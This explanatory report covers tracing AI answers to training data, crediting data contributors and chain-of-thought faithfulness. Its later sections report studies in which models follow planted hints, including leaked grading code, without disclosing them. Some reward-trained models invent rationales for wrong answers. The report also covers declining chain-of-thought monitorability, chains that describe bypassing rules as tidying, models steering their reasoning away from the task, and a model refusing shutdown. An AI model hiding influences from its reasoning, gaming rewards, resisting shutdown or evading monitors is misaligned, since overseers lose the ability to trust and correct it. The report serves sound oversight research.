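A correct reference is weak evidence about where an answer came from. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study of 274,000 references that GPT-4o gave from memory. Between 40% and 50% of them existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. *GhostCite* (2026) similarly reports that the references models repeated most consistently were to very famous papers, while 98.75% of the references they dated to 2025 were invented. Models seem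 to remember the papers that other texts mention often. They may have learned a reference from hundreds of bibliographies without training on the paper itself.

*EconCausal* (2025) tested whether 19 models could name an economics paper from a description of the study's setting. Closed models gave the correct title, journal and at least one author 22.7% of the time, while open models did so 0.6% of the time. Models that could name the paper were not consistently better at predicting its findings. A model can apparently learn a result without learning its source, or remember a paper but not its result.

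Models may do better when asked only whether an answer came from a supplied document or from what they already knew. In an example from *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether given a relevant document or an irrelevant one. It credits the document in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. When the researchers transferred parts of the model's stored internal state from one run to another, its report changed, so the report depends on something that happened during processing. But a model that already knows the capital would have said "Paris" without the relevant document, so crediting the document can be misleading. And when a model credits its own knowledge, it does not identify any training document.

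### When the weights and the data are closed

Most people use commercial assistants whose developers publish neither the weights nor the training data. The cat owner can still look for pages that support the answer. Liu and colleagues mention a feature of Google's Gemini app that highlights parts of a reply and shows similar results from Google Search. This helps users check facts, but it searches the current web, not Gemini's training data.

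Someone who suspects that a model was trained on a particular page can try membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data. The usual method measures how well the model predicts the text and classes it as training data if the score is above a threshold. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), such tests generally need the probability the model gave to each token. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that commercial services typically return only the generated text, and proposes a test that needs nothing else. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) also uses only generated text, questioning a model about a person or organisation to infer whether information about them was in its training data.

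Other researchers have worked on showing that a model did not train on particular data. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) describes a test for a whole dataset. The test requires token probabilities from the suspect model and from an open model that cannot have trained on the data, for example because its training ended before the data became public.

These tests can give wrong results even when the developer is honest. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed passages from a model's training data and retrained it, and it could still complete some of them word for word. A model can piece a passage together from similar texts. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that someone could also exploit this by planting text on the web that makes an honest developer's model produce false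 test results.

Even an accurate test would show only that the vet's page was in the model's training data, not that the page affected the model's answer about peace lilies.

Very few developers publish enough for outsiders to trace answers through all of training. Among the open models that *OLMo-Detect* considers, only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 come with published data for every stage, from pretraining to post-training. The developers of Pythia and GPT-NeoX published only the pretraining data, so outsiders cannot use those releases to trace anything a model learned later.

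Closed developers could still run such searches themselves, since OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data, as Liu and colleagues note. An index of the more than 10 trillion tokens behind Claude Opus 5 would need at least twice the disk space that the Allen Institute uses, so computing costs are not a serious obstacle to word matching. Companies may be more concerned about exposing copyrighted text and personal information in the training data, which Liu and colleagues warn the tool can do.

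## Crediting the people whose work and judgement shaped a model

Tracing tools return documents, but the cat owner asked which people's expertise the answer rests on. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, has long argued that AI systems should answer such questions. Under his proposal, called data dignity, a system would identify the people whose data most distinctively influenced a valuable output, and they might get paid for it.

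*Community by Design* (2025) traces data dignity to work by Lanier from 2013 and to later research on treating data as labour, which called for fair pay, recognition and decent working conditions. Lanier applied the idea to AI in a 2023 New Yorker essay, "There Is No A.I." In a talk about the essay, *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he proposed explaining a model's outputs by calculating the relative influence of particular inputs.

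Lanier gave an example in an interview with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, published as Eagleman (2025), *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?* Someone asks a chatbot for a Christmas card. The chatbot supplies the card along with its top twelve sources, out of an unlimited number, and the user can ask it to replace one of them. The argument for building such a system has four premises:

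- A model's outputs derive from people's work.
- Someone can identify the main contributors to a particular output.
- Those people deserve credit, and perhaps money, for that kind of contribution.
- Institutions could deliver the credit and the money.

### Whether the outputs are people's work

In USC Annenberg's short essay *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, Lanier describes AI as collaboration between people, not a new being. He accepts that the two descriptions are technically equivalent, so choosing between them doesn't depend on further facts about how models work. Boran (2026) reports in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* that Lanier compares a language model to Wikipedia, except that its contributors are less visible and their contributions far less voluntary.

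Eagleman objected that even if a chatbot names John Smith as the biggest influence on a poem, Smith was himself "just a vessel" for everything he had read and heard. Lanier replied that nobody can draw perfect boundaries between sources, but that people should treat human authors as sources anyway, partly as a matter of faith. Lanier argued that technology has to serve someone, and that engineers can't say whom unless they treat people as special.

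This is a reason to credit Smith, but it isn't evidence that he contributed more than the people he learned from. That distinction matters if ten thousand web pages copied one toxicologist's report on peace lilies. Lanier would defer to whoever wrote the source document and leave serious complaints about copying to the courts, which he calls "rough justice". But copyright generally protects wording, not facts, so the toxicologist would probably get nothing.

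Some training data has no human author. In one experiment, a model wrote lists of numbers, and training another model on them made it favour wolves. People designed that experiment, but they would be credited for arranging the training, not for anything in the data.

### Whether anyone can find the main contributors

A fact that appears on thousands of pages may have no main contributor. Lanier thinks the system should disclose this. For a very common answer, it could report that a million people share first place interchangeably. Lanier therefore wants to measure fungibility (how easily other data could have replaced a contribution) as well as influence.

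Lanier gave no formula for identifying distinctive contributors, but a developer could compare the effect of removing one page with the effect of removing every page that states the same fact. The ten thousand pages about peace lilies matter as a group, but any one of them could be replaced by another. If only one page states a fact, the two effects are the same, and that page's author is a distinctive contributor.

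This comparison would require the retraining or computationally intensive estimates described earlier. The *DataDignity* benchmark, which Lanier co-wrote, tests methods that need less computation, but they are designed to find support rather than influence.

Lanier also wants the list of sources for safety. A user might get instructions for making a bomb by disguising the request as a cake recipe, and a document about bombs among the top sources would reveal the disguise. Disguised requests are hard to trace, though, as the *DataDignity* tests with indirect questions showed. A safety check would be somewhat easier because it would only need to find some document about bombs, not the exact source.

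### Whether influence deserves credit

Influence can be accidental or unwelcome. The story about a man dying in the desert ranked among the strongest estimated influences on a model's refusal to be shut down, and its author might not want credit for that. Many payments would also be tiny. Lanier agrees that someone whose picture of a shoe contributed to a generated image might earn much less than a few nickels.

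Lanier's reply is mostly about the future. If AI systems pay for exceptionally useful data, people have a reason to create new kinds of it, and some might get rich. According to Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier on The AI future where humans get paid*, Lanier prefers this kind of economy to a universal basic income, which he considers unstable.

This argument about incentives could justify paying for new data even if nobody is owed anything for the old. Eagleman and Lanier like that the millionth cat picture would earn nothing, because artists would then try something original. But rewarding distinctiveness creates a problem for factual questions. The cat owner benefits from thousands of vets agreeing, yet none of those vets would be paid, and the most distinctive page about peace lilies might be the one that wrongly calls them safe. Influence scores can't show whether an output was valuable,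 so someone would have to judge that before paying for it.

### Whether institutions could deliver it

In an essay quoted by NAB Amplify, a trade site for the broadcasting industry, Lanier concedes that the system wouldn't necessarily account for the billions of people who made "ambient contributions" to large models. He expects it to include more people over time, as unions, guilds and professional groups get involved. For a widely known fact like the toxicity of peace lilies, every contributor may be an ambient one. The system could then describe the group but would have no individual to credit.

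NAB Amplify argues that people need collective bargaining power for their data to have value online, and objects that Lanier doesn't address this. *Community by Design* lists proposals for providing that power through data unions, data trusts, data cooperatives and "mediators" that would negotiate on people's behalf, an idea Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl suggested in 2018. These bodies would have the same difficulty as any union whose members are easy to replace. If a developer can drop one cooperative's pages on houseplants and its model can still give the same answers using everyone else's, the cooperative has little bargaining power.

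### Expertise that leaves no published document

Some of the people who shaped the answer may never have published anything about cats. A developer can hire a vet to write example answers, compare a model's answers, or draft grading rules that list what a good answer must contain, such as advice to call a vet. Another model can then use those rules to score thousands of answers.

Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI training, according to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists advertised hourly rates of up to $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. Advertised rates don't show what people typically earn or how long the work lasts. Experts now make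 up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Each job lasts only until machines can imitate the skill, according to Longreads's summary of an investigation by The Verge.

Other data workers earn far less. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, web traffic and the instructions workers receive. Most of the workers Posada encountered were in Venezuela. According to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026), some earned as little as 50 cents an hour during the pandemic, and most didn't know who they were working for or why. Thirty-eight interviews can't show how common this is across the industry, but a worker who doesn't know which company used their labels can't claim credit for them. Posada told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that similar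 gig-style terms are spreading to doctors and lawyers.

Companies also collect skills that workers may never have written down. In *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response*, McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026) describe robotics firms as a key example. A photograph with the article shows factory workers in Tamil Nadu wearing head-mounted cameras to record their movements.

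Developers disclose little about this. OpenAI's summary for California mentions human-labelled data, but Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that companies still effectively don't disclose how they acquire, label and evaluate such data. Orr's main complaint is that listing a dataset's contents doesn't explain why someone chose to include them. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers decide which pages to collect. Research on crawlers shows that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions.

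Without tracing the answer to particular sources, a developer could tell the cat owner, for example, that licensed vets wrote the grading rules for questions about poisonous plants. This would describe the expertise behind the answer better than a list of web pages, and an auditor could check it against employment records.

### How a rater's judgement reaches the model

Suppose a model writes two answers to a question about a dog that has eaten chocolate, and a vet chooses between them. Answer A tells the owner to phone a vet and answer B suggests waiting. The vet picks A, and that choice is the vet's entire contribution.

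*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes what typically happens next. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, on many such choices, and then uses it to adjust the language model. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

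If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the vet chooses A is about 73%. Because the vet chose A, training pushes the two scores further apart. The finished reward model scores many more answers than people could read. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as automating human judgement. Training on these scores adjusts the language model's weights so that it is more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well.

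The vet's choice about chocolate may therefore make the assistant more likely to recommend phoning a vet about a peace lily, though the vet never mentioned lilies. A word search or embedding search of the training data might find answer A, but a model wrote that text. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of answers, but the vet still contributes a choice between texts that the vet didn't write.

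A developer that recorded who made each choice could go further. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used influence functions to estimate how raters' choices affected a reward model. The method detected biases in the choices and could help guide non-expert raters towards experts' judgements. It could estimate the vet's effect on the reward model, but the developer would still have to calculate how the reward model changed the language model, and how that change affected the answer about peace lilies. With hundreds of thousands of comparisons in the training data, many raters would also be interchangeable.

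Tracing a curator's influence is harder still. Suppose an engineer writes a filter that removes forum posts, many of which claimed that peace lilies are harmless. The model's answer that the plants are poisonous may depend on that filter, but no document in the training data reflects the engineer's decision. Removal tests can't detect the filter's effect, because they only delete documents that are present. A researcher would have to put the rejected posts back and train the model again.

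### Paying musicians by attribution

Several music companies are trying to base payments on attribution. In July 2026 SOCAN, which collects royalties for more than 200,000 Canadian songwriters, composers and publishers, approved a start-up called Musical AI as a technology partner. According to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026), creators must opt in before an AI system can use their work. Musical AI's software then isolates the influence of each recording or composition on a generated track, and its reports can be used in royalty calculations. The title of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) shows that payment will come later than tracking.

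RTTNews' *Warner Music Group To Buy Sureel AI* reports that Warner Music Group agreed in June 2026 to buy a similar company, Sureel AI. ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026) describes Sureel's system, which breaks a work into elements and records how AI models use them. In a July 2026 press release, Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced that independent artists could use the system to track their compositions, lyrics and recordings in AI-generated content and earn revenue if they chose to take part. In Pyo's *Korean startup targets 'legal AI music' via copyright tracking* (2026), the chief executive of the Korean company Neutune says that attribution technology is ready to identify source recordings and measure their contributions, but that consent and licensing remain unresolved.

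These claims about what the tools can measure come from the companies that sell the tools or have deals with the sellers. "Influence" could also mean different things in each case. Neutune's Music DNA product scans generated tracks for source material, but a scan of a finished track can find only resemblance, not influence. Neutune also provides attribution for AI remixes, which should be easier because a remix starts from known recordings that the software can log. Sureel is to remain an independent platform, but Warner, the record company that will own it, could earn more if the software found more Warner music in the results.

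Independent researchers could test such tools by retraining a model without some of the contributors. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) did this for image generators, retraining models on random halves of the contributors and scoring each attribution method on how well it had predicted the results. A perfect match would score 100% and guessing about zero. Crediting contributors by pixel similarity scored −11.8% on a set of small photographs, −8.9% on celebrity faces and 11.2% on Post-Impressionist paintings. With a negative score, payments would tend to go to the wrong people. Some gradient-based methods also had negative scores.

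The researchers' own method, based on the Shapley value, did better than the others. But it measured contributions to a model's overall qualities, such as how attractive its images were, rather than to a single image. A royalty for one generated song would require measuring contributions to that song.

Companies can avoid this difficulty by paying for training instead of influence. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) reports that a deal between Symphonic and the AI company Sonilo promises to compensate artists for training, though questions about royalties and consent remain. A training fee only requires knowing which recordings the developer used. Lanier wants to reward the musicians who mattered most to a popular song, and a training fee can't do that. In *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music*, Isidore (2026) reports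 that people still disagree about who should get paid for AI music and how.

A company whose assistant searches the web could pay publishers for the pages the assistant fetches, since software can log them. Paying by citation would be less accurate. Abbas and colleagues found that models often attach citations to claims they made from memory, so some of the money would go to pages the answer didn't depend on.

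### Naming people who never agreed to take part

Musicians can opt in to these schemes through the organisations that already represent them, but many other people don't know that a developer used their data. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the chats contain sensitive personal information. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about their depression, mentions that their cat fell ill after chewing a peace lily, and the chat becomes training data. If a tracing tool later named them as a source, a stranger asking about houseplants could find out about the depression.

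*Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (2021) defines data dignity as including people's right to decide whether others can find, analyse or forget them. By that definition, naming someone without permission violates their data dignity even if the credit is accurate. A developer could contact contributors privately and name only those who agree. But it would first have to work out who wrote each page, and a database linking billions of web pages to real names would itself be a privacy risk. A union or guild could instead hold its members' names, collect payment on their behalf and pass it on without publishing who earned it.

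One way of protecting privacy conflicts with credit more directly. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), which proposes that people manage their data through trusts, suggests that a trust could require differential privacy from anyone training a model on its members' data. In its strictest form, this is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of training:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

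The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can raise the chance of getting a model that answers "poisonous" from 50% to at most about 55%. The guarantee protects people by limiting each person's influence, so a model trained with an ε that small could not have the distinctive contributors Lanier wants to pay. If ε is 3, one person's data can change the probability by a factor of up to about 20, which leaves room for distinctive contributors but protects them much less.

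People who object after training have fewer options. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* would let members withdraw their raw data from a trust at any time, but acknowledges that this doesn't remove what a trained model has already absorbed. Someone who first finds out from a list of credits that a company used their data could have their name taken off the list, but the model would still use what it had learned from that data.

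## Reasoning steps: whether the written reasoning produced the answer

The cat owner's third question is how the assistant arrived at "poisonous". Many assistants can offer more here than a guess about vets, because they write a chain of thought before they answer. The owner might read in it that peace lilies contain calcium oxalate, that the crystals irritate a cat's mouth, and that the owner should therefore get rid of the plant. Those steps may have produced the answer, but the sister's remark may also have been enough, in which case the model would have answered "poisonous" whatever it had written about the chemistry.

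### Raw reasoning, summaries and explanations

A user who wants to see a model's reasoning may get the raw chain of thought, but many services show a summary instead. If the user asks how the model reached its answer, the model writes an explanation after the fact.

Of these texts, only the raw chain can have helped to produce the answer, because it was already in the context when the model answered. Summaries and later explanations may be accurate, but they only describe what has already happened.

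Most people now see only a summary of a model's reasoning, because that is all that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, and recent GPT and Gemini models return. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared the company's own models with three outside models that give access to the full chain: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, and Kimi K2 Thinking. Anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model can read everything it writes.

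Users may not see even a summary of a model's reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tested GPT-6 Astra before release and found that the user interface left out up to 80% of the reasoning summaries on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. Professional evaluators can also lack access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing company Apollo Research had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it could not see the chains of thought of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

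A summary can drop the one sentence that mentioned the sister, and a reader who has only the summary can't tell whether the chain contained it. The owner then depends on both the chain matching what produced the answer and the summary matching the chain.

After-the-fact explanations are the easiest to get, since the owner only has to ask. In its 2025 work, OpenAI tested how much such questions reveal. Researchers left the original question, chain of thought and answer in the context and asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. A second model, the monitor, then had to work out what had happened. The follow-up questions helped the monitor, especially when the model had done little reasoning the first time. They helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, the part an ordinary user would see, than when it also saw the new chain of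 thought behind the reply. OpenAI concluded that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user".

### Planting a hint

Researchers have mostly tested written reasoning by planting hints, a form of the counterfactual test. Miles Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. According to Jia and Mu's summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models argued for answers that a bias in the prompt had produced, and did not acknowledge the bias. Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether models needed their reasoning at all, by making a model answer before its reasoning was complete or by removing some of the steps. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is removed, that half was not necessary for the answer.

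In April 2025 Anthropic used Turpin's approach on two models trained to reason at length, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The test works like this:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Estimate how many of those answers would have moved anyway, and correct for them.
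5. Have another model read each chain of thought and judge whether it mentions the hint and relies on it.

Anthropic used six kinds of hint.

| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| User's opinion | The user thinks a certain option is right but asks what the model thinks |
| Earlier answer | The conversation shows the model already giving the hinted answer |
| Visual pattern | A black square marks the right option in ten worked examples, and the hinted option in the new question |
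| Metadata | Tags beside the question list the hinted option as the answer |
| Leaked grading code | A few lines of code accept only the hinted option |
| Unauthorised access | A message tells the model that it has broken into the system, and gives an answer |

Correcting for chance can noticeably change the result. Suppose that, out of 100 questions with four options each, 40 answers move to the hinted option and 10 move to one of the two options that were neither hinted nor chosen before. The hint can't account for those 10, which average five per option, so about five of the 40 probably moved by chance as well. That leaves 35 changes attributable to the hint. If 14 chains of thought mention the hint, the corrected rate is 14 out of 35, or 40%, compared with 35% without the correction.

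On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the more worrying hints, such as the message about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Written reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

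Anthropic then trained models on questions where the hint pointed to a wrong answer and the training program rewarded that answer. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most versions of the test they mentioned it in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. Often they invented an argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a question asks which of four things raises the risk of cancer, the hint points to fish, and the model argues at length in its chain of thought that fish is correct.

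This closely resembles the participants who explained why they had picked a photograph they had rejected. The comparison is limited, because those people had no reason to expect a trick, while these models had been trained with rewards for the wrong answer. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in the study: exam questions don't normally come with hints, only two developers' models were covered, and the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning.

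### The same test on thirty models

A 2026 replication tested all six hints on ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight models. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of exam knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. All thirty models still followed hints, and followed correct hints more often than incorrect ones.

This contradicts several of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic had written in them that hint tests no longer worked because recent Claude models hardly used the hints, and in some settings "essentially not at all". It had therefore stopped treating the results as meaningful, and reported that it had no good replacement. In the replication, newer Claude models followed hints less than the 2025 models did, but far more than the cards had implied. Claude Fable 5 followed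 wrong hints more often than any other Claude model tested.

Among wrong hints, the leaked grading code changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers far more often than any other, and the user's opinion had almost no effect. A sister's mistaken remark might therefore have little effect on that model. But the black squares, which nothing in the prompt explains, still changed its answer on 24% of the questions that counted.

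All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. A likely reason is that a model can also reach the right answer by ordinary argument, so its written reasoning can present that argument and leave out the hint. It is harder to argue for a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. Part of the gap is an artefact of the experiment, which gives right hints only on questions the model first got wrong. A model sometimes gets such a question right on a second try without help. Dropping every question that a model ever answered correctly on its own reduced the median gap to 19 points. The samples for right hints were also small, with as few as 11 questions for some models.

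If the pattern holds outside exams, an assistant would be least likely to mention an outside influence when that influence was correct. The cat owner's sister is right about peace lilies, so the assistant could reach her conclusion and cite the chemistry without mentioning her.

The figures for R1 did not replicate. It followed wrong hints much less often than Anthropic had reported, and its chains looked far more faithful. The researchers could not explain why it followed fewer hints. The difference in faithfulness seems to come partly from the model that judged the chains. Claude 3 Opus found mentions of the hint much less often than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts. The older judge's results came close to Anthropic's published 39%, so that figure depends partly on the choice of judge. Nobody had independently established the correct verdicts, so there is no way to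 tell which judge was more accurate.

Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because for most closed models the judge could read only summaries of the reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and their summaries rarely mentioned it, but the raw chains of thought may have mentioned it more often.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tested how well a judge can tell faithful chains of thought from unfaithful ones, using chains that were already labelled. On five sets of chains from a Qwen3 model, a judge that read only the text had a balanced accuracy of 0.44 to 0.67, with an average of 0.575, while guessing would score 0.50. Their own method, which reads the model's activations at successive layers and stages of the chain, averaged 0.749. It needs the model's weights and labelled examples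 to learn from. A user has neither, and will usually not be able to tell from the text alone whether a chain of thought is faithful.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Hint experiments compare only a model's inputs and outputs. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku were active, and how those features affected one another, as the model added 36 and 59.

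The model used two routes at the same time. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 comes to somewhere in the nineties or just below. The other found only the last digit, using what was in effect a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give the answer, because if the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

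The researchers then asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. That method works, but they found no sign in the tracing that the model had used it.

The mismatch is unsurprising given how the model acquired each ability. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but learned to do addition through many small adjustments to its weights, which no text describes. A schoolchild who had never heard of Claude would have given the same explanation, so by Nisbett and Wilson's criterion the explanation shows no self-knowledge.

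The model described carrying the 1 after it had given the answer. If it had written that description first, the 15 and the carried 1 would have been in its context when it produced the 95, and it might have used them. A description that is false as an explanation after the answer can therefore be accurate as a step written before it.

This kind of tracing gives stronger evidence than any hint experiment, because researchers observe the computation directly. But Jia and Mu point out that it is laborious and has so far covered only individual examples. Nobody could do it for every answer a commercial assistant gives.

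### When the written steps do the work

Models can add two small numbers without writing out any steps, and they could answer most of the exam questions in the hint experiments that way too. Defenders of the chain of thought say this is why the results look so bad. A network can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce the next token. If a problem needs more, the model can write intermediate results in the text and use them later. Defenders therefore argue that, on hard enough problems, the chain must contain some of the reasoning that produces the answer. Anthropic raised this possibility about its own experiment. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and elsewhere, recommended that developers invest in reading models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but warned that the opportunity to do so may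 be fragile.

OpenAI gives a further reason for optimism, which is that developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding good final answers. If nobody grades the chain, training favours whatever text helps the model reach a good answer, whether or not it sounds convincing. Explanations addressed to users are different, since raters may well have rewarded earlier ones for sounding right. OpenAI's results at the end of 2025 fitted this account. A monitor that read the chain did much better in almost every setting than one that saw only the model's actions and answers, and longer chains were easier to monitor.

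However, rewarding good answers was not enough to make the written reasoning complete. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on hard maths and coding problems so that it would rely more on its reasoning. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other.

Jia and Mu tested whether the written steps produced the answer by altering them. For questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, they changed one step, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined the result, but if it reached a wrong one, the step had probably mattered. The table gives the share of altered chains that ended in a wrong answer.

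| Questions | Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma normally gets 86.5% of the school maths problems right, 74.8% of the general knowledge questions and 57.9% of the puzzles. The written steps mattered more on the sets where its normal accuracy was lower. On the maths problems, it nearly always reached the right total despite the planted mistake, usually without mentioning it.

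The rows are not quite comparable, because the researchers changed numbers in the maths problems but inserted false statements in the others. They therefore also changed numbers in a set of hard, multi-step arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of Gemma's altered chains ended in a wrong answer, about 16 times the rate for school maths. Jia and Mu think their cleanest evidence comes from comparing subjects within the general knowledge questions, which all had the same format and the same kinds of alteration. Across 29 subjects, the share of Gemma's altered chains that ended in a wrong answer ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The exact percentages are less certain, because two people who checked a random sample attributed 24% of outcomes on the hard puzzles to the altered step, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Their figures were 15% for general knowledge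 and zero for school maths, so the order stayed the same.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill followed planted mistakes much less often than the other two models, and more of its reasoning chains seemed to include a correction. It was the only one of the three that had learned from a model trained to reason at length. All three models are small by current standards, so the largest commercial models may not show the same differences.

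Jia and Mu note that the experiment measures whether the text affects the answer, not whether it correctly describes the rest of the computation. A model that has memorized a sum could write an accurate account of it and still ignore an error introduced into that account. Conversely, written reasoning can affect the answer and still leave something out. An assistant could calculate a toxic dose step by step, using every figure to reach its answer, and never mention that it took poisoning seriously because of the sister's remark.

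A model that has learned that peace lilies are poisonous to cats doesn't need to reason to answer the cat owner's question. Written reasoning is most likely to have played no part in producing the answer when the question is this easy. The steps would deserve more trust if the owner had asked how long to wait before worrying about a four-kilogram cat that ate half a leaf yesterday evening and has vomited twice, assuming the model had no ready answer.

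### Shorter chains in 2026

The reply from difficulty works only for problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and there are now fewer of these problems. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out what a model did, and why, from the evidence it sees.

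OpenAI measures it by giving Astra a task and having another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answer a question about what Astra did. The question might be whether a planted hint influenced Astra's answer, or which of a few possible methods Astra used to solve a maths problem. The score drops if GPT-5.6 Sol misses real cases or raises false alarms. In these tests, nobody told Astra to hide anything.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths. The main cause was that Astra's chains were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The shorter chains often left out or weakened the evidence the monitors needed. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

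It did not close on others. One set of health questions, called "Patient Opinion", appears to include a patient's view in the question, as the cat owner's question included the sister's. This shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave "an independent-looking rationale". Turpin and colleagues had described the same failure three years earlier, and it still occurs in Astra, one of the most capable models released.

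On the same set of questions, Astra's final answers cited the planted influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement in faithfulness. Its chain of thought, however, was less open than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI had found the opposite pattern in 2025. This is only one of many tests, and a monitor that could see everything, including the chain, the actions and the answer, still generally did worse on Astra than on its predecessor.

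Wording matters as well as length. Some of the tests use coding tasks that a model can't complete within the rules. When GPT-5.6 Sol found a way around the rules, its chain tended to describe the step as bypassing the constraint. Astra's chain often described such a step as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI does not think this wording has to be deliberate, but it makes the chain harder to interpret.

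When OpenAI switched off Astra's written reasoning, the model also completed a far wider range of tasks than earlier models could. Some of these tasks required an immediate numerical answer, so Astra could not write out the steps in its answer instead. UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch the reasoning off, but written reasoning is weaker evidence of how a model got its answer if the model could have managed without it.

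Recent OpenAI models have also become better at shaping their reasoning text on request. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little ability to do this, and described that as a good thing. The test pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain keywords or to write only in lower case. Longer chains are harder to control, so it is fairest to compare chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

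In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which was to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Its written reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air. Astra still answered correctly, so the written reasoning did not produce the answer.

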